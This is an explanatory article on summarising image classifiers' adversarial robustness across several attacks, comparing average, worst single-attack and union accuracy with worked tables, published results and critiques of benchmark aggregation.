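# Average and union accuracy: summarising a model's robustness to many attacks

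## What does it mean to test a model against many attacks?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it err. To measure it, researchers run an attack, a procedure that alters each test input within stated limits, and count how many inputs the model still gets right. A thorough evaluation uses several attacks, because a model that withstands one often fails against another. This produces a separate accuracy for each attack. To compare models, researchers usually reduce these accuracies to the average accuracy over the attacks, the union accuracy, or both. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right under every attack. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

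The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the photograph's colour values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a later overview of the field. The altered picture, which looks the same as the original to a person, is called an adversarial example.

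The attack calculates these changes, though they look like noise. For every value in the image, it computes which direction of change would increase the model's loss (the number that training reduces, which grows as the model gets more wrong), then takes one small step in that direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. They explained that each step shifts the model's internal sums very little, but the effects add up across the thousands of values in an image because they all push the same way, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

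An attack needs limits, because otherwise it could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that an attack may use, and the budget, written epsilon, limits the size of the alterations. Researchers try to choose both so that the true label stays the same throughout the set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy strictly, as the share of images on which the model is right for *every* member of the perturbation set. Nobody can check every member for a network of realistic size, so papers report robust accuracy as the share of test images still classified correctly under a given attack.

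### The attacks that recur

Most attacks on images add something to each colour value, and the total change is measured with a norm, a formula that turns thousands of small changes into one number. The choice of norm greatly affects what the attacker may do. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

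An l-infinity budget limits how much an attack can change any single value. At the common setting of 8/255, the attack may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most about 0.03, which leaves a faint haze over the whole picture.

An l2 budget limits straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of 0.5, an attack can change every value by about 0.009 or change a single value by half its range.

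An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it suits attacks that change a few values a lot. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used an l1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. That is enough to flip seven values from one end of the scale to the other, but spread over the whole image it is less than one 8-bit step per value. They paired it with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Changing every value by the full 4/255 makes a total change of about 48, six times the l1 budget. Flipping even one value exceeds the l-infinity budget, so neither perturbation set contains the other.

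All these norms only roughly measure what people notice. If the whole picture moves sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, yet the l2 distance is large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this observation in an attack called StAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their colours directly. StAdv computes a small displacement for every pixel, fills in the new image by blending the neighbouring pixels at the displaced position, and penalises displacements that differ between neighbours, so that the picture bends smoothly. It succeeded in about 99% of attempts against two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. The original version has only this penalty and no hard limit, so comparing models at a fixed StAdv budget requires adding one.

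Attacks can also go outside the norms by changing an image's colours. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, usually shortened to ReColor, which recolours the entire image with a single function. Every pixel of a given red, for example, becomes the same lighter red. The attack limits how far any colour may shift, and a smoothness penalty keeps similar colours moving together. Because edges and shading survive, the shifts can be larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before anyone notices them. ReColor cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.0%.

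### Training against one attack

The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it learns. The training program runs an attack on each batch of images and trains the model on the attacked versions with their correct labels. It then attacks the updated model and repeats the process. Goodfellow's group used this method with FGSM on handwritten digits and reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

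Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change from the allowed set S, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. For the attack they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the change back into S whenever a step takes it outside.

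Training requires choosing a specific set S, and in their experiments it was an l-infinity ball. A model trained this way gets no training on perturbations outside that ball. Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Their l-infinity-trained model kept 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks but only about 19% against l1 attacks (a figure calculated from the average they report). The drop was smaller for a model trained on l1 attacks, which scored 66.2% against l1 and 53.4% against l-infinity. A third model, trained on small rotations and shifts, scored 0.0% against l-infinity attacks.

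Training on more varied attacks solves only part of this problem. Tramèr and Boneh got better all-round models by training on two kinds of attack at once, but these still fell short of what separate specialist models achieve. They also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in one artificial task with two classes. Each input has one strong feature that usually indicates the class, and many weak features that each lean only slightly towards the right answer but are reliable when summed. An l-infinity attack can shift every weak feature a little and so reverse their sum, but the strong feature is too large for it to flip. An l1 attack can flip the strong feature by spending its whole budget on it, but the same budget achieves nothing when spread over all the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to the l1 attack, and one that relies on the weak features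 is vulnerable to the l-infinity attack. With suitable budgets, no classifier can get its average error over the two attacks below one half, which is what a constant guess achieves. The theorem does not cover real photographs, which are messier, but the measured trade-offs look similar.

### What a failed attack proves

If an attack alters an image and the model mislabels the result, the perturbation set for that image contains an adversarial example, which anyone can check. If the attack finds nothing, either the set contains no adversarial example or the attack was too weak to find one, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on strict robust accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

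Mądry's CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The model and the perturbation budget were the same in all three attacks, so the scores differ only because the attacker searched harder.

The gap can be far wider than that. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested dozens of published defences, and one of them scored 89.48% under one attack and 0.00% under another at the same l-infinity budget. Under the first attack alone, it would have seemed close to the most robust CIFAR-10 model. One known cause of such failures is overconfidence. When a model assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and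 an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to go in, even though adversarial examples still exist. On another defence, Croce and Hein found that dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. Combining attacks helps even when none of them fails badly, because attacks of similar strength often break different images. On one defence, robust accuracy was 31.19% against the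 strongest of the four and 29.35% against all four together. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein still offer it only as a minimal test, because a defence that passes may fail against an attack designed for it.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and other colleagues set up so that defences would face the same attacks at the same budgets. The CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, and each norm has its own ranking. Within a ranking, all four of AutoAttack's attacks search the same perturbation set, so the most damaging result is the best estimate of a model's robustness, and hardly anyone disputes using it. But the l-infinity ranking does not test defences against l1 changes,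 StAdv or ReColor. Once an evaluation includes those as well, the scores measure robustness to different kinds of change, and it is no longer obvious how to combine them.

### Two models and three attacks

The following numbers are invented. They give the robust accuracy of two models under three attacks, on the same test images.

| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 72% | 45% |
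| StAdv | 60% | 44% |
| ReColor | 12% | 43% |

Six numbers are easy to read, but published comparisons may cover a dozen defences and as many attacks, so readers want one number per model to rank them by. Even in this small example, the ranking depends on which number they use. Model A does better in two of the three rows and has the higher average, 48% against 44%, but its worst result is 12%, while Model B never drops below 43%. If attackers can choose their method, they will use ReColor on Model A, and its better results in the other rows won't help. If nobody is choosing and the three kinds of change occur about equally often, Model A makes fewer mistakes. It also matters whether the defender knew of ReColor when training the model.

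The table also doesn't show what share of images each model gets right under all three attacks. For Model B it could be 43%, if ReColor causes errors on every image that the other two attacks do. It could be far lower if the three attacks cause errors on different images. Calculating it requires the results for each image.

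## How are average and union accuracy computed, and how far apart can they be?

Researchers compute both numbers from a record of which images the model classified correctly under each attack. Here is such a record for ten invented images, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error.

| Image | l-infinity | StAdv | ReColor | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
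| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share correct | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

If the model gets image 10 wrong even without an attack, the image counts as an error in every column, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

The average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under the three attacks, (70 + 60 + 50) / 3, or 60%. The worst single-attack accuracy is 50%, under ReColor. The union accuracy is 30%, because only images 1, 2 and 3 have no zero in their rows.

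The average can also be computed along the rows, with partial credit for each image. The model withstood two of the three attacks on image 4, so this image adds two thirds of a correct answer to the average. It adds nothing to the union accuracy, which doesn't include partial credit.

### Why "union"?

Tramèr and Boneh defined both measures as error rates. Write S for a perturbation set, r for a change from that set, and err(x + r) for a function that equals 1 if the model mislabels the altered image and 0 if it doesn't. The error rate against one set is then

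R(S) = E [ max over r in S of err(x + r) ]

where E stands for the average over images. For several sets S₁ to Sₙ there are two ways to go on:

R_avg = (R(S₁) + ... + R(Sₙ)) / n

R_max = R(S₁ ∪ ... ∪ Sₙ)

Average accuracy is 1 − R_avg and union accuracy is 1 − R_max. Tramèr and Boneh thought R_avg shows most clearly how robustness to one kind of change trades off against robustness to another, but they considered R_max the more natural measure for security.

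The "union" (∪) in the name refers to the changes available to the attacker, who may use any change that belongs to at least one of the sets. The name can mislead, because the images that count as correct form an intersection. The model must withstand the l-infinity attack, StAdv and ReColor on each of them, so adding another attack can reduce the number of correct images but never increase it. The attacker can't combine a recolouring with a distortion unless the evaluation includes an attack that does so.

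When all the attacks search the same perturbation set, as AutoAttack's do, combining them only makes the search more thorough. When they search different sets, combining them also expands the range of perturbations the attacker can use.

Since attacks can miss adversarial examples, a union accuracy measured with them is an upper bound on the strict value. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) computes a lower bound, using proofs instead of attacks. It calculates upper and lower limits on each of the model's output scores over the l1, l2 and l-infinity sets around an image. The image counts only if, in all three sets, the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class. The share of images that pass is called union certified accuracy. When both bounds are available for the same model and budgets, the strict value lies between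 them.

### The possible range

The three numbers always come in the same order:

union accuracy ≤ worst single-attack accuracy ≤ average accuracy

The union accuracy is never higher than the lowest accuracy under a single attack, because an image that counts towards the union accuracy has a 1 in every column and so counts towards the accuracy under each attack. The lowest accuracy is never higher than the average accuracy. All three are equal only if every attack breaks exactly the same images.

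There is also a limit from below. Call the error rates under the separate attacks e₁ to eₙ. The attacks together break the most images when no two of them break the same one, and then the broken share is the sum of the error rates. Therefore

union accuracy ≥ max(0, 1 − (e₁ + ... + eₙ))

This is Boole's inequality from probability theory, which many textbooks call the union bound.

If two attacks leave a model with accuracies of 70% and 50%, its average accuracy is 60%. Out of 100 images, the model misclassifies 30 under the first attack and 50 under the second. If the 30 are all among the 50, the model still gets 50 images right under both attacks. If the two groups don't overlap, the model misclassifies 80 images under one attack or the other and gets only 20 right under both. The union accuracy can therefore be anything from 20% to 50%, with the same average throughout. If the failures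 were statistically independent, the second attack would succeed on half of the 70 images that the model got right under the first, and the union accuracy would be 35%.

Where a model falls in this range depends on how much the attacks overlap in the images they break. It is near the top when the failures are nested, meaning that the weaker attacks break few images that the strongest one doesn't, and near the bottom when each attack breaks images that the others don't.

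More attacks usually widen the range. If three attacks each have a 40% error rate, the rates add up to more than 100%, so the lower limit is zero. The lower limit is also zero for the invented Models A and B in the previous section, so the accuracies in that table don't guarantee that Model B has the higher union accuracy.

Union accuracy can depend heavily on how much the failures overlap. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier after briefly fine-tuning it with E-AT, their fast method of training for several norms. Its accuracy was 44.3% under l-infinity attacks, 68.1% under l2 and 48.7% under l1, an average of 53.7%. With these accuracies, the union accuracy could be anything from 0% to 44.3%. If failures under the three attacks were independent, it would be 0.443 × 0.681 × 0.487,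 or 14.7%, but the measured value was 42.2%.

The l-infinity attacks alone broke 55.7% of the images, and adding the other two norms raised the broken share to only 57.8%. Some of this overlap is automatic, because the model mislabelled 17.3% of the images before any attack and those count as failures for all three norms. If failures among the remaining images were independent, the union accuracy would be about 21.5%. Croce and Hein measured about twice that, so the attacks tended to break the same images even among those the model had first labelled correctly.

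Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same pattern. Their best CIFAR-10 model for l-infinity and l1 attacks had an average accuracy of 64.1% and a union accuracy of 61.1%. With two attacks, each image on which the model withstands only one adds half a correct answer to the average and nothing to the union, so the gap is half the share of such images. The 3.0-point gap therefore means that the model withstood only one attack on 6% of the images, and both or neither on the other 94%. Tramèr and Boneh suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the kind of change.

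They also used the top of the range as a target. A single model that matched their l-infinity and l1 specialists would have an average accuracy of 68.6%, and its union accuracy would be 66.2% if its failures were fully nested. Their model was about five points short on both measures, so poor overlap between its failures can't be the main reason for the shortfall.

The gap between average and union accuracy is the sum of two drops, one from the average to the lowest single-attack accuracy and one from there to the union accuracy. Only the second depends on whether the attacks break the same images, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that they break different ones. Tramèr and Boneh's model trained only on l-infinity attacks had an average accuracy of 44.9% and a union accuracy of 16.4%, a gap of 28.5 points. Its accuracy under l1 attacks was only about 19%, so about 26 of those points come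 from one attack being far more damaging than the other.

### Attack bundling

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued against the then-common habit of reporting the worst single-attack accuracy instead of the union accuracy. That number might seem a good enough substitute when failures overlap this much, and researchers can read it from the table without keeping a record for each image. The report accompanied an addition to CleverHans, a software library of attacks, that does what Goodfellow called attack bundling.

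A bundled attack runs every attack on an image and keeps an altered version that causes an error, if any of them found one. Only after doing this for every image does it calculate the error rate. In terms of accuracy, the two approaches perform the same operations in opposite orders:

worst single-attack accuracy = min over attacks of [ mean over images of correct(image, attack) ]

union accuracy = mean over images of [ min over attacks of correct(image, attack) ]

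Here correct(image, attack) is the 1 or 0 from the table at the start of this section. Taking the minimum after averaging over images selects one attack (column) for the whole test set, whereas taking it before averaging selects the most damaging attack for each image (row).

Goodfellow illustrated the difference with two images and two attacks, where one attack breaks only the first image and the other breaks only the second. The model's error rate is 50% under either attack, and therefore under the worst single attack, but an attacker with access to both can break every image. More generally, if n attacks each break a different one of n images and no other, the error rate is 1/n under each attack and the bundled error rate is 100%. With a thousand images and a thousand attacks, the average accuracy and the worst single-attack accuracy would both be 99.9%, and the union accuracy would be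 zero. Zero is the lower limit that Boole's inequality gives here, since the error rates add up to exactly one.

He also stated when each figure would be exact. The error rate of the worst attack equals the true worst-case error rate only if a single attack finds an error on every image where one exists. Bundling only requires that at least one attack in the bundle finds the error on each of those images, and it can be a different attack for each image. Both figures are lower bounds on the true error rate, and the bundled one is always at least as tight.

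Union accuracy also applies to tests that people don't usually describe as several attacks. PGD often starts from a random point, and a researcher who runs it from ten starting points and counts an image as broken if any run succeeds is computing union accuracy over ten attacks. Tramèr and Boneh used 20 such restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein tested each norm with two versions of PGD. The accuracies "under l1" or "under l-infinity" in such papers are therefore already union accuracies over smaller groups of attacks, and the average accuracy is the mean of these.

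Goodfellow pointed out that bundling could also select the smallest change that fools the model on each image, and that sorting the images by the size of this change would give the error rate at every budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation on this principle in *Adversarial Frontiers*. For each norm, they run a pool of attacks that look for small changes, take the smallest successful change for each image, and plot the share of images that need a larger change than a given budget. An attack that is weaker overall can still contribute, because it may find the smallest change on some images. The curve depends on which attacks are in the pool, and a new attack could lower it at any budget.

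### How often does bundling change the result?

Goodfellow's example with n attacks is an extreme case. The following year, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the result for the worst attack is in practice often very close to the result calculated image by image. They still recommended the image-by-image calculation because it is strictly more informative. It also avoids stalemates in which one defence does better against one attack and a rival does better against another.

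Published results for l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks mostly support their remark. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, a training method that considers all three norms at every step of the attack. Its CIFAR-10 model had accuracies of 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0% against these attacks, and a union accuracy of 47.0%. In *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (2021), a publicly released MSD model had a lowest accuracy of 47.5% and a union accuracy of 46.1%. The lowest accuracy and the union accuracy are even closer in *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to an existing training method.

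The table shows some of these results alongside two others from Croce and Hein. The last column is the product of the separate accuracies, which would equal the union accuracy if the model's failures under each attack were independent.

| Model | Attacks | Average | Worst single | Union | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2O | l-infinity, l2 (larger budget), l1 | 44.5% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 8.6% |
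| MSD | l-infinity, l2, l1 | 55.1% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 16.4% |
| E-AT, fine-tuned | l-infinity, l2, l1 | 53.7% | 44.3% | 42.2% | 14.7% |
| Trained on l2 only | l-infinity, l2, l1 | 40.5% | 25.3% | 20.9% | 4.7% |
| E-AT, larger network | eight dissimilar attacks | 40.4% | 30.5% | 15.9% | below 0.1% |

Geometry explains part of the near-perfect nesting in the S2O results. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, and the l2 budget in that row is 1.5. The l-infinity set therefore nearly fits inside the l2 set, and a strong l2 attack should find most of what an l-infinity attack finds. *S2O* also reports results for an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5. The largest l-infinity change then has an l2 distance of about 0.43, so the l-infinity set lies entirely inside the l2 set, and in principle adding l-infinity attacks can't lower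 the union accuracy below the accuracy under l2 attacks alone. The worst single-attack accuracy and the union accuracy were both 59.9%.

The model trained only on l2 attacks has a wider gap of 4.4 points. It does badly against both l-infinity attacks (27.3%) and l1 attacks (25.3%), the two norms whose perturbation sets differ most. The other attacks succeed on about one in six of the images that the model still classifies correctly under the l1 attacks.

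In the last row, the worst single-attack accuracy is nearly twice the union accuracy. Croce and Hein tested the model on eight attacks unlike those in its training. Some changed a few pixels, a patch or the border of the image, and others added fog, snow or striped noise, stretched the image, or exploited JPEG compression. The border attack did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 30.5%, but the model classified only 15.9% of the images correctly under all eight. Its failures under different attacks overlapped far more than they would by chance, but with eight attacks, even a modest number of separate failures under each adds up.

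So the remark by Carlini and colleagues holds best for similar attacks, and they warned elsewhere in the same paper against filling an evaluation with those. Their example was PGD and an older method that differs only in the starting point. Running both adds little because they mostly break the same images. When researchers follow this advice and choose dissimilar attacks, the worst single-attack accuracy becomes a less reliable substitute for the union accuracy.

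### Three kinds of attacker

The three measures correspond to attackers with different amounts of information. An attacker who picks one of the three attacks at random for each image needs to know nothing about the model. In the ten-image table, this attacker can expect four errors, which corresponds to the average accuracy of 60%.

An attacker who knows which attack works best overall, but has to use the same one on every image, will choose ReColor and cause five errors. This result corresponds to the worst single-attack accuracy. To make this choice, the attacker needs only the results of an earlier test of the same model.

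Union accuracy corresponds to an attacker who picks the best attack for each image separately. This attacker uses ReColor on image 4, StAdv on image 6 and the l-infinity attack on image 8, and causes seven errors. To do this, the attacker has to find out how the model responds to several altered versions of an image before choosing one.

Goodfellow discussed when this assumption is too strong. An attacker with no access to the model can't check which version fools it. They can still test the versions on substitute models and send the one that fools most of them, but it may not fool the target. An attacker who can send inputs and see the outputs can try every attack again, unless the service bans accounts that seem to be experimenting. A ban doesn't help against someone who has a copy of the model and can experiment in private.

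Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the model may not have time to run many attacks on an image if it isn't known in advance and the altered version has to be ready at once. If the model has random components, a version that fooled it in a trial may also fail when the attacker sends it again. Goodfellow's solution was to run each version through the model several times and choose the one that succeeds most often.

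Many real attackers would fall between the extremes, and researchers can calculate a model's accuracy against them from the record for each image. Suppose a service bans an account after two failed attempts on an image, and the attacker knows from earlier tests which pair of attacks works best. In the ten-image table, the l-infinity attack followed by ReColor leaves images 1, 2, 3 and 6 correct, and no other pair leaves fewer. The model's accuracy against this attacker is 40%, halfway between the 50% for a single attack and the 30% for all three.

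## What does average accuracy hide?

A model can fail completely against one attack and still have a respectable average accuracy. Goodfellow made up a table to show this, with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks, which give an average accuracy of about 62%. A model with 62% accuracy under each attack would have the same average, but no single attack would fool it on more than about 38% of the images. Anyone who can run the strongest attack in Goodfellow's table can fool the model in the table on 99% of them.

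The more attacks a suite contains, the less a single failure lowers the average. If a model misclassifies every image under one of n attacks and none under the others, its average accuracy is (n − 1)/n, or 90% with ten attacks. An average has to be above this level before it rules out a total failure, because

worst single-attack accuracy ≥ max(0, n × average accuracy − (n − 1))

With ten attacks, even an average accuracy of 95% guarantees only 50% accuracy under the worst attack. The published averages in the previous section's table range from about 40% to 55%, so on their own they don't rule out 0% accuracy under the worst attack.

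Goodfellow objected to papers that list many attacks and argue that a defence is strong because it does well against most of them, but he accepted such lists as a diagnostic tool. If a model withstands attacks that follow its gradient but fails on altered images made with a different model, its gradient probably no longer points towards the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Their model, trained on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks, seemed to resist l1 and l2 attacks that follow the gradient, but attacks that don't use the gradient cut its accuracy to 52%. Averaging the two results would hide the difference that reveals the problem.

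### The DEEPSEC ranking

DEEPSEC, a platform on which Ling and colleagues re-implemented many attacks and defences to compare them, ran into this problem in 2019. Its CIFAR-10 table put a defence called NAT in bold because it had the highest average security over all the attacks. NAT is a weak form of adversarial training, and it was already known to be less accurate than Mądry's defence in every norm under stronger attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called the average "fundamentally the wrong evaluation", since security depends on the worst case.

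DEEPSEC had other problems besides averaging. Ling's group made the altered images using an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, which is a much weaker test than attacking each defence directly. Their version of Mądry's defence also used a small network, mixed clean images into the training and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Ranking the defences by their lowest scores might also have put the wrong one first, because those scores would have come from the same flawed experiments.

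Carlini's other objection to the average would apply even if the experiments were flawless. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks in three norms: l-infinity, l2 and l0, which counts how many values an attack changes. Carlini explained that a robustness of 60% then means an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick a norm at random, with a 50% chance of l-infinity, 45% of l2 and 5% of l0, and then pick one of the attacks for that norm at random. He pointed out that no attacker would choose attacks this way.

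A plain mean weights each kind of attack by how many attacks of that kind the researchers happened to run. If half of the attacks in the suite are l-infinity attacks and one in twenty is an l0 attack, the l0 attacks count a tenth as much as the l-infinity attacks, even if nobody chose that weighting.

### Adding an attack can reverse the ranking

The scores below are invented, and these Models A and B are different from those in the opening section. Model A has an accuracy of 70% under PGD with an l-infinity budget and 30% under StAdv. Model B has 55% and 48%. B has the higher average, 51.5% against 50%.

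If a researcher adds a near-copy of PGD and both models score the same on it as they did on PGD, A now leads by 56.7% to 52.7%, although neither model has changed and the new attack provides no new information about them.

An easy attack can have the same effect. An attack that breaks few images beyond those the models already get wrong mostly measures clean accuracy. Suppose A scores 90% under such an attack and B scores 84%. Adding this attack to the original two puts A's average accuracy one point ahead of B's.

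Researchers may also run one attack at several budgets and include each result separately in the average. For example, against PGD at a small, a standard and a large budget, A might score 80%, 70% and 52%, and B 68%, 55% and 41%. Against StAdv at three budgets, A might score 46%, 30% and 14%, and B 61%, 48% and 32%. The table shows the average accuracies for each choice of suite.

| Suite | Model A | Model B |
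|---|---|---|
| PGD, StAdv | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| PGD, near-copy of PGD, StAdv | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| PGD, StAdv, easy attack | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| PGD at three budgets, StAdv at one | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| PGD at one budget, StAdv at three | 40.0% | 49.0% |

Model A leads by five points or trails by nine, depending on the suite. Model B's worst single-attack accuracy is higher in all five rows.

If B leads A by g points on average over n attacks, adding another attack reverses the ranking when A beats B by more than n × g points under it. Here that threshold is 2 × 1.5, or 3 points. A beats B by 15 points under the near-copy and by 6 under the easy attack, so adding either one would reverse the ranking. In a suite of twelve attacks, A would need to beat B by more than 18 points under the new attack to overturn the same lead. A single addition is therefore less likely to reverse a ranking in a large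 suite, but a large suite can also contain more near-copies.

Including an attack that affects two models equally shrinks the gap between their average accuracies without changing their order. This happens with attacks that every model withstands and with budgets so large that no model could withstand them. DEEPSEC included l-infinity budgets of 0.5 and more, at which an attacker can turn any image solid grey. If two models both score zero at such a budget, the gap between their averages shrinks and may become smaller than the measurement noise. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

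### Rigging a leaderboard

A developer who knows how a leaderboard combines its scores can aim for the easiest improvement. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* for language-model benchmarks made up of many tasks. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks whose test data the developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed the model would then score 100% on those tasks and the same as before on the rest, which makes cheating easier than it usually is.

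When the leaderboard uses the mean, the best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the total gain closes the gap to the leader. The typical model had to be trained on 28% of the subjects in MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and 54% of the 24 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Ranking by the median score raised the share to 40% on MMLU but lowered it slightly, to 50%, on BIG-Bench Hard. Mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate, requiring 78% on MMLU and 92% on BIG-Bench Hard. It is the share of competing models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks, so a huge gain on one task counts for no more than coming first on it.

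Training against the attacks in a suite is an ordinary, legitimate defence, but it can raise the mean without improving a model's weakest result. In the two-attack example, A's developers need to gain a little more than 3 percentage points in total across the two attacks to overtake B's average. They can gain all of them under PGD, where A is already strong, and leave its accuracy under StAdv at 30%.

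Mean win rate wouldn't have prevented the near-copy from changing the result. A and B tie in the original suite, with one win each, but A wins two of the three attacks after the near-copy is added. Another weakness is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. According to Gordienko and colleagues, this was one reason why HELM, a large language-model evaluation that had started with mean win rate, used the mean score for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard.

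### Giving near-copies less weight

One way to stop duplicates from distorting an average is to make them share their weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed calculating the weights from the results. Its method, Nash averaging, is based on a game in which one player picks models to get a high score and an opponent picks tasks to keep the score low. Both may spread their choice over several options. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their mix, and the opponent's mix gives the task weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly, so exact copies of a task split the original's weight.

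Balduzzi's group tried Nash averaging on 54 Atari games and 20 players, most of them programs. The plain average suggested that the best programs were better than humans. Under Nash averaging, the human player tied for first place, and the group concluded that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs.

For Models A and B, however, the method puts all the weight on StAdv. B is more accurate than A under StAdv, and B is less accurate under StAdv than under PGD, so neither player has a reason to switch. The scores become 30% and 48%. Adding copies of PGD would not change these scores, but neither would improving A under PGD if its result under StAdv stayed the same. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged that the method takes an adversarial view and removes control from the user, and that the weights depend on which models are compared.

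Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) stresses the practical benefit of being able to include all the data without first removing redundancy. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) rejects methods that ignore copies of tasks, because they may judge a model on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and because they leave no way to give important tasks more weight. The second objection is serious for attack suites, because an evaluator may have good reason to believe that PGD-like attacks are more common than StAdv, and Nash averaging can't use that information.

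Two attacks are rarely exact copies. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes weights designed for near-copies. The evaluator defines a distance between attacks. The weighting rule must give every attack some weight, give nearly equal weights to very close attacks, and leave the weights of distant attacks almost unchanged when someone adds a near-copy. In the example, StAdv would keep its weight of about one half, and the two versions of PGD would get about one quarter each. The averages would return to roughly 50% and 51.5%.

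The result then depends on the distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the evaluator to choose. The distance between two attacks could be based on how they change an image or on how often they break the same images. These distances can differ, since two attacks that use different norms may break almost the same images, as the previous section showed.

### The case for averages

Despite these problems, an average is the right measure for some questions, such as whether robustness to one kind of attack comes at the expense of robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem about l-infinity and l1 attacks answers this question for their artificial task, because it shows that the average error rate must be at least 50%. The same limit on the union error rate alone would be a weaker result, since the average error rate could then be as low as 25%, with each attack breaking a different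 quarter of the images.

The average also reflects progress against any single attack. If Model B's developers raise its accuracy under PGD from 55% to 65%, the average rises by five points, while the worst single-attack accuracy stays at 48%. Someone testing a new training method wants to see this improvement, even if an attacker could still switch to StAdv. Tramèr and Boneh applied the same idea to training in their "avg" strategy, which trains on the altered images from all the attacks instead of only the most damaging version of each image.

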